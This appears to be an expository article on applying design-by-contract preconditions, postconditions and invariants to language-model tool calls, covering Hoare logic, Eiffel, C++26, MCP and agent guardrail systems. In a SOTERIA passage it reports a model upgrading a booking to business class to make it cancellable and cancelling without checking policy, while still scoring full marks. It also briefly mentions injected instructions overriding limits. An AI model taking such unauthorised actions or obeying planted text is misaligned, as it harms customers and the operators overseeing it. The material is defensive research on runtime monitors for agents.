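# Lessons from design by contract for specifying language model tool calls

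## Preconditions, postconditions and invariants, from Hoare logic to tool calls

Design by contract is a method of building software in which each routine (a named piece of program that other pieces can call) has a contract stating what its caller must ensure and what the routine then guarantees. Bertrand Meyer named the method in 1986, in connection with the design of the programming language Eiffel. A contract has up to three kinds of clause. A precondition must be true before the routine runs, and the caller is responsible for it. A postcondition must be true when the routine ends, if the precondition held, and the routine is responsible for it. An invariant is a condition on stored data that every operation must preserve.

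Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to language models that act by calling tools. A tool call is a structured message in which a model names a function, such as a search or a payment, and its arguments for an ordinary program to run. The model is an unusual caller because its output varies from run to run, and text it reads in an email or on a web page can steer it.

A shop lets a model issue refunds through a routine `issue_refund(order, amount)`. For each order, the shop stores two totals, `paid` and `refunded`. The precondition is that the shop has approved the order for a refund, and that the amount is positive and at most `paid` minus `refunded`. The postcondition is that `refunded` has increased by the amount. The invariant is that `refunded` never exceeds `paid`. If a customer paid $80 for an approved order and has already been refunded $30, the precondition allows a call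 for $50 but not one for $60.

### Triples and proofs

Conditions of this kind began as a tool for proving programs correct. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three articles that started the field: Alan Turing's "Checking a large routine" of 1949, Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" of 1967, and a 1969 article by C. A. R. Hoare. Floyd had worked with flowcharts. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, credited the treatment to Floyd, applied it to program text instead, and introduced the notation that now bears his name, the Hoare triple:

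`{P} C {Q}`

P and Q are statements about the program's variables, and C is a piece of program. The triple means: if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C ends. (Hoare put the braces around the program, and later writers moved them to the conditions.)

The triple does not guarantee that C terminates. Logicians call this partial correctness; total correctness adds the claim that C terminates. Hoare's worked example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, shows the difference. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. Hoare proved in twelve lines, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r < y whenever the program ends. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. Hoare knew that his rules gave no basis for proving termination.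 He thought it was probably better to prove what holds if the program ends, and to have the machine give a warning if it had to abandon a run.

Three of Hoare's rules are enough for a short program without loops:

- *Assignment.* For P to be true after `x := f`, the statement P with f written in place of x must be true before it.
- *Composition.* From `{P} C1 {R}` and `{R} C2 {Q}` follows `{P} C1; C2 {Q}`.
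- *Consequence.* Given `{P} C {Q}`, one may put in place of P any statement that implies P, and in place of Q any statement that Q implies.

Here is the heart of the refund routine in two lines, with a variable `left` for what the customer could still get back:

```
refunded := refunded + amount
left := paid - refunded
```

The aim is to show that `left` is never negative afterwards. The proof runs backwards from that goal.

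1. `{paid - refunded ≥ 0}` second line `{left ≥ 0}`, by assignment.
2. `{paid - (refunded + amount) ≥ 0}` first line `{paid - refunded ≥ 0}`, by assignment.
3. `{paid - (refunded + amount) ≥ 0}` both lines `{left ≥ 0}`, by composition.
4. If `amount > 0` and `amount ≤ paid - refunded`, then `paid - (refunded + amount) ≥ 0`, by arithmetic.
5. `{amount > 0 and amount ≤ paid - refunded}` both lines `{left ≥ 0}`, by consequence.

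This proof covers every order and every amount, including those nobody thought to test. Step 4 uses only the precondition's upper limit on the amount. A refund of minus $20, which would charge the customer, also leaves `left` at zero or more, so the clause `amount > 0` must protect something that this postcondition doesn't cover.

The rule of consequence determines whether one piece of program can follow another. The first piece's postcondition must imply the second's precondition. If it does not, the two triples may both be true, but we can't conclude anything from them about the two pieces run in sequence.

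Hoare also saw such conditions as a form of documentation. He wrote that the most rigorous way to document a subroutine is to state what holds of its variables before and after it runs. Anyone proving a larger program correct can then use the proved statement as a lemma, and can swap in any other subroutine that satisfies it. In 1969 Hoare expected proofs to stay difficult even for very able programmers, and perhaps to apply only to quite simple designs. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled wanting axioms strong enough for programmers to write correct programs and weak enough to allow many efficient implementations. A good contract for a tool call has to strike much the same balance.

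### Meyer's contracts

Eiffel kept the conditions and dropped the demand for a proof. In Eiffel, a routine belongs to a class, which is a description of a kind of object together with its data and operations. The order is therefore the object itself, and the refund contract might look like this:

```
class ORDER
feature
    is_approved: BOOLEAN
    paid, refunded: INTEGER

    issue_refund (amount: INTEGER)
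        require
            approved: is_approved
            positive: amount > 0
            covered:  amount <= paid - refunded
        do
            refunded := refunded + amount
        ensure
            grown: refunded = old refunded + amount
        end
invariant
    never_over: refunded <= paid
end
```

The `require` clause holds the precondition and the `ensure` clause holds the postcondition. The keyword `old` stands for the value an expression had when the routine began. Without it, a postcondition could not express that something had grown. The words before the colons are labels that let an error report identify the clause that failed.

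The class invariant must hold once an object exists, and again whenever a call from outside begins or ends. In the middle of a routine it may lapse for a moment. In Hoare's terms, each routine has to satisfy

`{invariant and precondition} body {invariant and postcondition}`

The reasoning resembles Hoare's rule for loops, under which, if one pass through the loop keeps a statement true, any number of passes will too. Meyer applied this reasoning to the calls an object receives over its lifetime. If every routine preserves `refunded <= paid`, so does any sequence of routine calls.

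Meyer also added a business metaphor, in which the caller of a routine is the client, its provider is the supplier, and each has duties that benefit the other.

| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Client (the code that asks for a refund) | Ask only on an approved order, for a positive amount no larger than what is left | After the call, `refunded` has grown by exactly that amount |
| Supplier (`issue_refund`) | Raise `refunded` by the amount and keep it within `paid` | No need to handle unapproved orders, negative amounts or refunds that are too large |

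Hoare's triples only relate states of a program. The table assigns responsibilities, and a rule about fault follows from it. A broken precondition is a bug in the client, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier. When a call for $60 arrives on the $80 order, the failure shows up at the entrance to `issue_refund`, but nothing in that routine needs repair. The programmer should look at the code that worked out $60. If on the other hand a proper call for $20 raises `refunded` by $2, the client has done its part and the fault lies inside the routine. (Fault is harder to place once programs pass routines to one another as arguments, and inheritance brings rules of its own about which clauses a subclass may change.)

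The bottom right cell of the table surprises people trained in defensive programming, in which every routine guards against every bad input. Under a contract, the supplier may assume that the precondition holds. If both parties test it, they add code and make it unclear who was responsible for the test. Meyer did not extend this assumption to input from outside the program.

### Checking while the program runs

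If nobody has proved that the conditions hold, the program can test them as it runs, which is called runtime assertion checking. On entry to a routine, the program evaluates the precondition and stores the values that the `old` expressions will need. On exit, it evaluates the postcondition and the invariant. A false result shows which clause failed, in which call, and, by the fault rule, which party is at fault.

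Such a check covers only the runs that take place. Suppose a programmer writes the body of `issue_refund` as `refunded := amount`, forgetting to add the old total. The old total is zero on the first refund for any order, so the postcondition `refunded = old refunded + amount` holds and the check passes. The bug appears only on a second refund. If $30 of an $80 order has already been returned, refunding another $20 sets `refunded` to 20 instead of 50. A shop that rarely refunds an order twice might run this code for months before a check fails. An attempted proof would fail immediately, because the assignment rule requires `refunded` to be zero beforehand and the precondition doesn't imply that.

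A runtime check also cannot show that a routine will terminate, because the postcondition is evaluated only after the routine ends. It can evaluate only what the program can compute from data within its reach, so it can compare two totals in a database but cannot tell whether the money arrived at the customer's bank. The check must also have no side effects. Hoare's rules assumed this of evaluating any condition, and a condition that altered `refunded` while testing it would make the checked program different from the unchecked one. Runtime checks do have one advantage over proofs about program text, in that they test what the machine did, whereas a proof depends on the compiler and machine behaving as the axioms say.

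What should a program do when a condition turns out false? The designers of C++26, the forthcoming edition of the C++ language, left the answer open on purpose. The proposal by Rosten, Sandoe and Voutilainen and their co-authors provides for preconditions, postconditions and assertions in the middle of a routine, though not for class invariants, and gives each assertion one of four "evaluation semantics". Romania's paper *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (2025) sets out how they differ. Applied to the $60 refund, they come to this:

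- *Ignore.* The program never tests the condition. The refund goes through and `refunded` reaches $90 on an $80 order.
- *Observe.* The program calls a violation handler, a routine that might write a line in a log, and then carries on. The refund still goes through, and the shop has a record of it.
- *Enforce.* The program calls the handler and then terminates. According to a guide by the C++ site wrocpp, the handler can avert termination by throwing an exception, which passes control back to code that may know how to recover.
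- *Quick-enforce.* The program terminates at once and calls no handler. The guide recommends this for safety-critical systems that should fail fast and restart.

Whoever builds the program chooses among these, often with a single compiler flag. The GNU compiler GCC 16.1, released on 30 April 2026, enforces conditions by default and accepts a flag for any of the other three options. The person who writes a condition therefore cannot know whether the program will ever check it.

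Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that the first international approval ballot on C++26 failed, mostly because of objections to contracts. Five national bodies raised concerns about contracts for the first time and voted to disapprove because of them. In November 2026 the committee rejected requests to remove the feature and added a label that marks a condition as always enforced. The adopted paper guarantees that, for such a condition, "program execution will not continue past the contract assertion if it is violated", whatever the settings for the rest of the program. The committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send out the revised standard. A second ballot has yet to take place, so contracts in C++ are nearly final.

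The shop wants its refund routine to refuse a bad call, leave the totals unchanged and tell the caller why. None of the four modes does quite this, but enforcement with a handler that throws an exception comes closest. The other three are plainly wrong for a refund service, because two pay the money anyway and quick-enforce shuts down the whole service over one bad request. Refusing with an explanation is also the usual practice with tool calls.

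### What happens in a tool call

A language model by itself produces only text. The program around it, the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A refund request passes through the following steps.

1. The author of the tool writes a definition, consisting of a name, a description in plain language, and a schema for the arguments. The schema is usually in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the shape of structured data.
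2. The harness obtains the definition and places it in the model's prompt, together with the customer's message and whatever else the model should know.
3. The model generates a message such as `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "A-17", "amount": 60}}`. No money has moved at this point. The message is a piece of text that asks for something.
4. The harness parses the message. It may compare the arguments with the schema or ask a person to confirm, and it then passes the request to the program that provides the tool.
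5. That program runs the function or refuses.
6. The result, or an error message, goes back to the harness, which adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then produces another tool call or an answer for the customer.

A definition for the refund tool could read:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an approved order. The amount must not exceed
                  what the customer paid minus earlier refunds.",
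  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order":  { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Of the three `require` clauses in the Eiffel version, the schema includes only one, that the amount is positive. The other two appear only as English in the description, which the model may or may not follow. The schema cannot express them because it describes only the arguments, while approval and earlier refunds are recorded in the shop's database. Adding `paid` and `refunded` as arguments would not help, because standard JSON Schema cannot compare one argument with the difference of two others, and the model would be supplying the figures that the check relies on.

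Within its limits, a schema can do more than check types. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built a small banking demonstration around a tool called `transfer_funds`, which requires a compliance approval code for any transfer above $10,000. One version of the tool stated this rule in its description. The other encoded it in the schema, making the code a required field when the amount exceeds 10,000. Caldeira sent both versions a $12,500 transfer without a code, and both calls failed. The first version passed the call to the ledger, which enforces the rule itself and refused the transfer. The agent received only "transfer rejected", and the attempt ended there. The second version checked the arguments against the schema before the ledger ran and returned an error naming the missing field. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt, tried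 again and completed the transfer. This is a single staged case, and Caldeira deliberately left out the code, noting that a capable model will often include it on the first attempt, so it is little evidence of how often schemas help. It does show that, as with Eiffel's labels, an error report is more useful when it identifies the condition that failed.

Software can use a schema to check the arguments after the model has written them, or to make a malformed message impossible to write. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Under schema-constrained decoding, the software that picks the tokens rules out any that could not lead to a message that fits the schema, then draws from the rest. Caldeira notes that some decoding engines can do this for the schema features they support.

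Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a message. If the message is completed, it parses and matches the schema, or at least the part of the schema that the engine handles. This is partial correctness in Hoare's sense, since a message cut off by a length limit has no such guarantee. The decoder doesn't check whether values are correct, so it will accept order A-17 when the customer asked about A-71, since both are strings. It also has no information about permission, so it can't distinguish an approved order from an unapproved one. Nor does it account for timing. If $50 is left on the order, two successive calls for $30 have the same form, but the first satisfies the precondition and the second violates it.

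Caldeira's banking schema shows that a tool call can have the correct form without being authorized. For amounts above 10,000, the schema requires an approval code equal to a fixed string, which is written in the schema itself. Caldeira says this string is a placeholder and that a production system would verify the approval on the server. But if an engine that supported the conditional rule used this schema to constrain decoding, it would force the model to write the correct code after any such amount, whether or not anyone had approved the call. The output would match the schema, but the code would not be evidence of approval.

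### What the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare

Many harnesses and tools communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to language models. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits and announces the current version, which is named after its release date. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027.

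According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, and may add a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. The input schema covers the formal part of a precondition, and the output schema covers the formal part of a postcondition. If a tool has an output schema, the server (the program that provides the tool) must return structured results that conform to it, and the harness should validate them. An output schema for `issue_refund` could specify that the result includes a number called `refunded`, but not that this number is $20 higher than before, because the notation has nothing like `old`. The specification has no field for conditions on stored state or for invariants.

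The annotations come closest to describing what a tool does to the world. Four yes-or-no fields indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. A tool without annotations is treated as the worst case on all four. The third is valuable for `issue_refund` because, if repeated refunds are marked as not harmless, the harness can avoid automatically resending a call that timed out. But the annotations are only hints, and the harness must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a C# reference page, warns that they may not describe the tool's behaviour faithfully.

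A post of 16 March 2026 on the Model Context Protocol blog lists questions for anyone proposing a new annotation, including one that Meyer would recognise: "Is it a hint or a contract?" If an annotation's value depends on its being true, the post argues, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, where something can enforce it. A server can declare that a tool is read-only even if the tool can delete files. By that standard, most of what MCP lets a tool declare about its effects is documentation, and only the two schemas are enforceable.

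Other features of the protocol affect contracts less directly. Since the July version, MCP has kept no session between calls. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. Soria Parra and Delimarsky found that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. It also gives the client another obligation that it may fail to meet, so the specification advises servers with logged-in users to check on every call that the caller has a right to the identifier it presents. A server can also answer a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the harness then repeats the call with the answer attached. The shop could use this to obtain an approval when it is needed.

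MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, which the harness should show to the model so that it can correct itself. Tool execution errors include out-of-range arguments, violations of business rules, and failures of the service behind the tool. In Meyer's terms, the first two are typically broken preconditions, and therefore bugs in the client, while a failing service is the supplier's problem. MCP gives all three the same flag. The specification sorts errors by whether the model is likely to be able to fix them, which is useful for the harness but does not identify whether the client or the supplier was at fault.

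### One message under two contracts

The fault rule needs a client and a supplier, and in a tool call the model is both. The harness calls the model much as a program calls a routine, so in that exchange the harness is the client and the model is the supplier. The harness must give the model a prompt with the tool definitions and the facts it needs, such as what the customer paid and what the shop has returned. The model's postcondition is that any tool call it returns names a tool on the list and has arguments that fit the schema. The same reply is also a request to the tool. In that second exchange the model is the client and the tool is the supplier, so the reply must meet the tool's precondition.

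The call to refund $60 on the order with $80 paid and $30 refunded meets the contract with the harness, because it names a real tool, the order is a string, and 60 is a number above zero. But it exceeds the limit in the `issue_refund` clause `amount <= paid - refunded` by $10, so the model has made an error only under the contract with the tool.

Under the rules of composition and consequence, the two exchanges can be chained only if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second. "The arguments fit the schema" implies that the amount is positive, but not that the order has approval or that the amount is at most $50. The second precondition may therefore not hold even if both contracts are sound and both parties honour the first.

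In an ordinary program, a programmer could close that gap by proving that the calling code never computes an amount above what is left. Hoare's article opens by claiming that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text, which is a fair description of `issue_refund`. A language model is a program too, but no known method derives a theorem about refund amounts from its billions of numerical weights. On the model's side of the message, the remaining option is to check each reply at runtime, as it arrives.

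The Model Context Protocol (MCP) departs from Eiffel on who checks a precondition. In Meyer's design by contract, the client must guarantee the precondition and the supplier may rely on it. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, so the tool has to check for itself what its client was supposed to guarantee.

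## The view that contracts carry over: check each tool's conditions before and after the call

On one view, nothing essential changes when the caller is a language model, because a tool is ordinary code. `issue_refund` has the same contract whether the request comes from a cashier's screen, a web form or a model. A checker outside the model can test the conditions before and after each call, and refuse a call that breaks the precondition. In Hoare's notation, the checker enforces `{P} tool {Q}`, which requires no proof about the model itself, where little can be proved.

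### Why the check need not trust the model

The argument for this view comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the principle to agents. Suppose money can leave the shop only through `issue_refund`, and the routine refuses any amount above `paid - refunded`, which it reads from the shop's own database. Then no refund above the limit goes out, even if the model misreads the order, obeys an instruction planted in an email, or serves someone who wants to defraud the shop. This is true for every message the model could send, so the shop doesn't have to estimate which messages are likely, and the limit still holds when it switches to another model.

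This view depends on the premise about access. If the model can also run database commands with the shop's password, the check in `issue_refund` offers no protection. The model must also be unable to change the figures that the check reads, and the condition itself must be correct.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, grades constraints by what can break them. A prompt-only constraint, such as the refund limit in the tool's description, fails whenever the model makes a mistake or injected text overrides the limit. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint cannot fail because the model has no means of breaking it, as when the shop never gives it the refund tool. On this scale, the view that contracts carry over is advice to move conditions from the prompt into code.

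Some conditions can't be checked before a call, because a precondition can only test information the program already has. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for capping what agents consume, uses an external monitor that adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit, whether or not the model cooperates. But a model call's token count is available only when the call ends, so the monitor can prevent the next call but can't keep a single large one within the limit. A refund limit is easier to enforce because the amount is in the message, where the program can check it before the call.

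### A refund through ToolGate

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the view almost literally, giving each tool a Hoare-style contract. Suppose a customer paid $80 for order A-17, has already received $30 back, and now wants another $20. The conditions and scores below are made up for the example, but the steps are ToolGate's.

1. *Set up the state.* ToolGate keeps a "symbolic state", a list of facts that each have a key, a value and a type. At first it holds what the customer's message contains, such as `order = "A-17"`, a string. After that, only results that pass a check may enter.
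2. *Ask for a tool.* The model reasons about the request until it writes a marker that it needs a tool, with a short description of the need.
3. *Find candidates.* A retrieval model picks the ten tools whose descriptions best match the need, and a second model scores them. Say three matter here: `issue_refund` with 0.5, `look_up_order` with 0.3 and `message_customer` with 0.2.
4. *Filter by precondition.* The precondition of `issue_refund` requires `approved = true` in the state. The state has no such entry yet, so ToolGate drops the tool.
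5. *Renormalise.* ToolGate divides the remaining scores by their sum, 0.5, so that they add up to 1 again. `look_up_order` now has probability 0.6 and `message_customer` 0.4.
6. *Run the tool.* Say ToolGate selects `look_up_order`. It generates the arguments and runs the tool, which returns `approved = true`, `paid = 80` and `refunded = 30`.
7. *Commit or discard.* The postcondition requires these three fields with the right types. The result passes, so ToolGate writes it into the state and shows it to the model.

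On the next round, `issue_refund` passes the filter. ToolGate generates the arguments A-17 and 20, and the tool pays the refund and returns `amount = 20` and `refunded = 50`. A ToolGate postcondition can refer to the result and to the state before the call, which serves the same purpose as Eiffel's `old`. It can therefore require the returned total to equal the recorded total plus the returned amount. Since 50 = 30 + 20, the check passes and ToolGate adds the new total to the state.

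In symbols, with `rank(t)` for the score of tool t, and `ok(t)` equal to 1 if the state satisfies its precondition and 0 if not, step 5 is

`p(t) = rank(t) × ok(t) / sum of rank(u) × ok(u) over all candidates u`

ToolGate's equations specify drawing a tool at random with these probabilities, but its published algorithm goes through the candidate list in order and keeps the first tool that passes both checks.

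The algorithm also tests the precondition *before* it generates the arguments. ToolGate defines a precondition as a function of the state alone, so it can require that the order has approval and that something is left to refund, but not that the amount in the call is at most what is left. If the argument generator writes 60 instead of 20, the call passes the filter. If the tool has no check of its own, it pays, and the returned total of 90 satisfies the postcondition above, because 90 = 30 + 60. Adding `refunded <= paid` to the postcondition would catch the error, but only after the money is paid. One could record the requested amount in the state and test it there, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that the generator copies that figure into the call. Eiffel's clause `amount <= paid - refunded` avoids this problem because it compares the argument itself with the stored totals. Generating the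 arguments first, then testing the precondition on the state and arguments together, would be a small fix.

Liu and colleagues report that ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool invocations on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks on working MCP servers, with 17.6% rejected at the precondition and 11.8% at the postcondition. The largest group of precondition rejections, 8.4% of all invocations, involved invented values, such as nonexistent file identifiers. A test that runs before the arguments exist could not have caught these, so the results do not quite match the algorithm, and the experiments may have used a repaired version of it.

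A failed postcondition causes more serious trouble. ToolGate discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next candidate. In an example from the paper, a user asks what the weather is like, and a weather service returns 72 degrees and sunny. That answers the question, but the postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate makes an extra query to a second service. If `issue_refund` pays the $20 but its reply omits the new total, ToolGate leaves the state at `refunded = 30`, although the database has 50, and tries any other refund tool on the list, which may pay the customer again. Discarding a result keeps bad data out of the model's prompt, but it does not undo the action. When a tool changes things, a failed postcondition is a reason to stop and find out what happened.

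ToolGate's formal guarantee is also weaker than it looks. One equation gives probability zero to any run that violates a precondition or a postcondition. The filter ensures this for preconditions by multiplying an inadmissible tool's score by zero. The equation can hold for postconditions only if rejected results do not count as part of the run, because the weather example contains a violation and still ends in an answer. An appendix defines a step as safe if the postcondition held and the state was updated whenever the precondition held and ToolGate accepted the result. But ToolGate accepts a result only if the postcondition holds, so almost any step is safe by definition.

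Ruling out bad runs also doesn't make good ones likely. If no candidate satisfies its precondition, the sum in the formula is zero and the algorithm returns a failure. A gate that rejected every call would satisfy the guarantee, much as a program that never terminates satisfies every Hoare triple. Experiments are needed to show whether ToolGate gets tasks done.

### What the ToolGate experiments isolate

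Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran the models on three of the six domains in MCP-Universe and on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web interfaces with tasks in three groups. The baselines were five methods of planning tool calls. The simplest, ReACT, alternates between reasoning and acting, and the others search over or plan sequences of calls.

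ToolGate completed the most tasks with every model in every group. On ToolBench it led the best baseline, a search method called ToolChain\*, by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 it completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in the three groups, against 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5%. On MCP-Universe, with the same model, it completed 45.45% of the 33 repository management tasks and 90.0% of the 40 financial analysis tasks, against 39.39% and 85.0%, a lead of two tasks in each domain. When a language model judged the quality of the solutions on the third ToolBench group, ToolGate scored lower than ToolChain\* with two of the four models. With DeepSeek, it scored 81.3% against 88.8%.

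These comparisons combine the effects of contracts with those of ToolGate's retrieval and search. An ablation, in which the experimenters switch off one part at a time, separates these effects better. The figures are average success rates, in percent, over the three MCP-Universe domains.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| Without the precondition check | 52.5 | 34.5 |
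| Without the postcondition check | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| Without either check | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| ToolChain\* | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| DFSDT, a depth-first search | 38.3 | 27.8 |

Without its contracts, ToolGate does slightly worse than plain depth-first search, so its retrieval cannot explain its lead. The checks clearly help, but the postcondition check also steers the search, because a failure sends ToolGate to another tool. More than half of the postcondition rejections were empty replies, which a one-line rule to try another tool when nothing comes back would also catch. The ablation doesn't test such a rule without contracts, so it doesn't show how much the tool-specific conditions add. The experiments also score completed tasks, not harmful calls, so they are good evidence that contracts make an agent more effective but hardly any evidence that contracts prevent harmful calls, such as a refund that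 should not have been issued.

### Rules, verified plans and proofs

Three other designs put enforcement outside the model but differ in what they check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that intercept planned actions. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan the model has written, then checks each call. Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof with every call.

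| Design | What it checks, and when | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate, by Liu and colleagues | The recorded state before a call; the result before recording it | The arguments are right, and the record matches the world |
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | Each planned action, against rules for dangerous cases | Someone has written a rule for each such case, and its test recognises the case |
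| SOTERIA, by He and colleagues | The plan before the start; each call and its arguments before it runs; each result | The contracts describe the tools correctly, and the rules capture the policy |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues | A proof, before each call, that no modelled outcome breaks the contract | The models cover everything the tools can do, and the agent has no other way to act |

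An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is *not* a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The check describes the case that calls for intervention, so it is the negation of a precondition. For the shop, a rule triggered by `issue_refund` could check whether the amount exceeds what is left to refund and stop the agent if so. A rule can also run a prepared action or tell the model to examine its own plan. With that last option, the model chooses the next action, so the argument that enforcement need not depend on the model does not apply.

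Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and allowed 58 of them as harmless, including all 24 in a category called "unsafe deserialization". For a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Self-driving software obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating a rule took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 to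 25 seconds for an agent run, so checking every call would add little delay.

SOTERIA comes closer to Hoare's original programme because it verifies the plan before any of it runs. The model writes its plan in a small programming language with branches and conditions. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to show that every call in the plan meets its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. For each call, Dafny must show that the facts established by the postconditions of earlier calls, together with the branch condition, imply that the call's arguments satisfy the precondition. This check uses Hoare's rules of composition and consequence. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

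SOTERIA's preconditions have the opposite limitation to ToolGate's. They apply to a tool's inputs, so `amount > 0` fits, but they have no access to stored totals. The clause `amount <= paid - refunded` must go into a policy rule, which could require an earlier lookup of the same order that showed enough money left. SOTERIA checks such rules against the record of previous calls. (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which introduces a system called ContrAgent, likewise writes its requirements over an agent's whole history.)

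The model that carries out the plan can depart from it, so a monitor tests every proposed call, with its actual arguments, before the call runs. If a tool's result violates the postcondition, SOTERIA aborts the run. The rationale is that the contract must have misdescribed the tool, which makes proofs based on it worthless. Aborting is the right response for refunds, and it avoids ToolGate's risk of a second payment.

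He and colleagues ran SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. No SOTERIA run violated a policy rule, whereas the best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, against 56.0% and 46.5% for the best baseline. Completion alone is a poor measure, as one unguarded run shows. Asked to cancel two reservations, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one to business class, apparently to make it eligible, and received full marks on the benchmark despite cancelling both without checking whether the passenger had already flown.

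The perfect score needs some discounting because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected some of these rules while auditing the results. Zero violations therefore shows that the monitor enforces its rules, but not that the rules capture the airline's policy. The gain in completed tasks is also less certain than it appears from the main figures. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the file and document tasks, Opus finished 18.6% under SOTERIA and 30.2% with no guardrail, though most of those runs with no guardrail broke a rule.

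An ablation on the airline tasks measured the effects of the proof and the runtime monitor separately. Verifying plans and building them from reusable parts raised the share of tasks without a violation from 74% to 80% with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 54% to 58% with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%. This strongly supports checking at the call, since a model can depart from even a verified plan. The plan also helped Opus complete an exchange for a retail customer. Without it, the model made eleven lookups and then handed the case to a human.

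The same experiments show that putting a monitor outside the model is not enough. He and colleagues used AgentSpec as a baseline, translating their rules into its format. Between 46.5% and 93.0% of tasks then finished without a violation, depending on the model and the benchmark. The lowest rate, 46.5% with Opus on the file and document tasks, was below the 55.8% with no guardrail. Presumably part of the policy was lost in the translation, since a monitor blocks only what its rules can express.

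### A proof with every call

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the parties write down what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each call keeps it true. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. This partly restores Meyer's division of labour, except that the supplier no longer trusts the client to meet the precondition without proof.

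For the refund, let the constraint C be `refunded <= paid`. The shop also supplies a model D of what the tool may do: during a call for amount a, `refunded` may take any value from its old one up to the old one plus a, and `paid` stays the same. Leaving aside changes between the agent's last look at the data and the call, the agent must prove:

```
for every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C:
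    D allows at least one outcome from s, and
    every outcome that D allows from s satisfies C
```

If the agent can see that the shop received $80 and has refunded $30, a call to refund $50 requires 30 + 50 ≤ 80, which Lean, the system's proof language, can prove automatically. A call for $60 requires 90 ≤ 80, which cannot be proved. If the agent cannot see the `refunded` total, the proof must also cover the case in which the shop has already returned all $80, so the agent cannot issue a positive refund until it has looked up the order. C does not rule out negative amounts or unapproved orders, so the shop must add preconditions that do. It does this by letting D allow no outcome when either precondition fails, which makes the first line of the requirement false.

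The full requirement also covers what may change while the agent prepares its proof. If a clerk can refund the same order in the meantime, the proof must allow for that refund, and possibly no refund amount will pass. The shop could then send the clerk's refunds through the same gate, or have the tool reread the total as it pays. ToolGate's recorded state may also be out of date by the time a tool runs, but ToolGate has no such requirement to guard against this.

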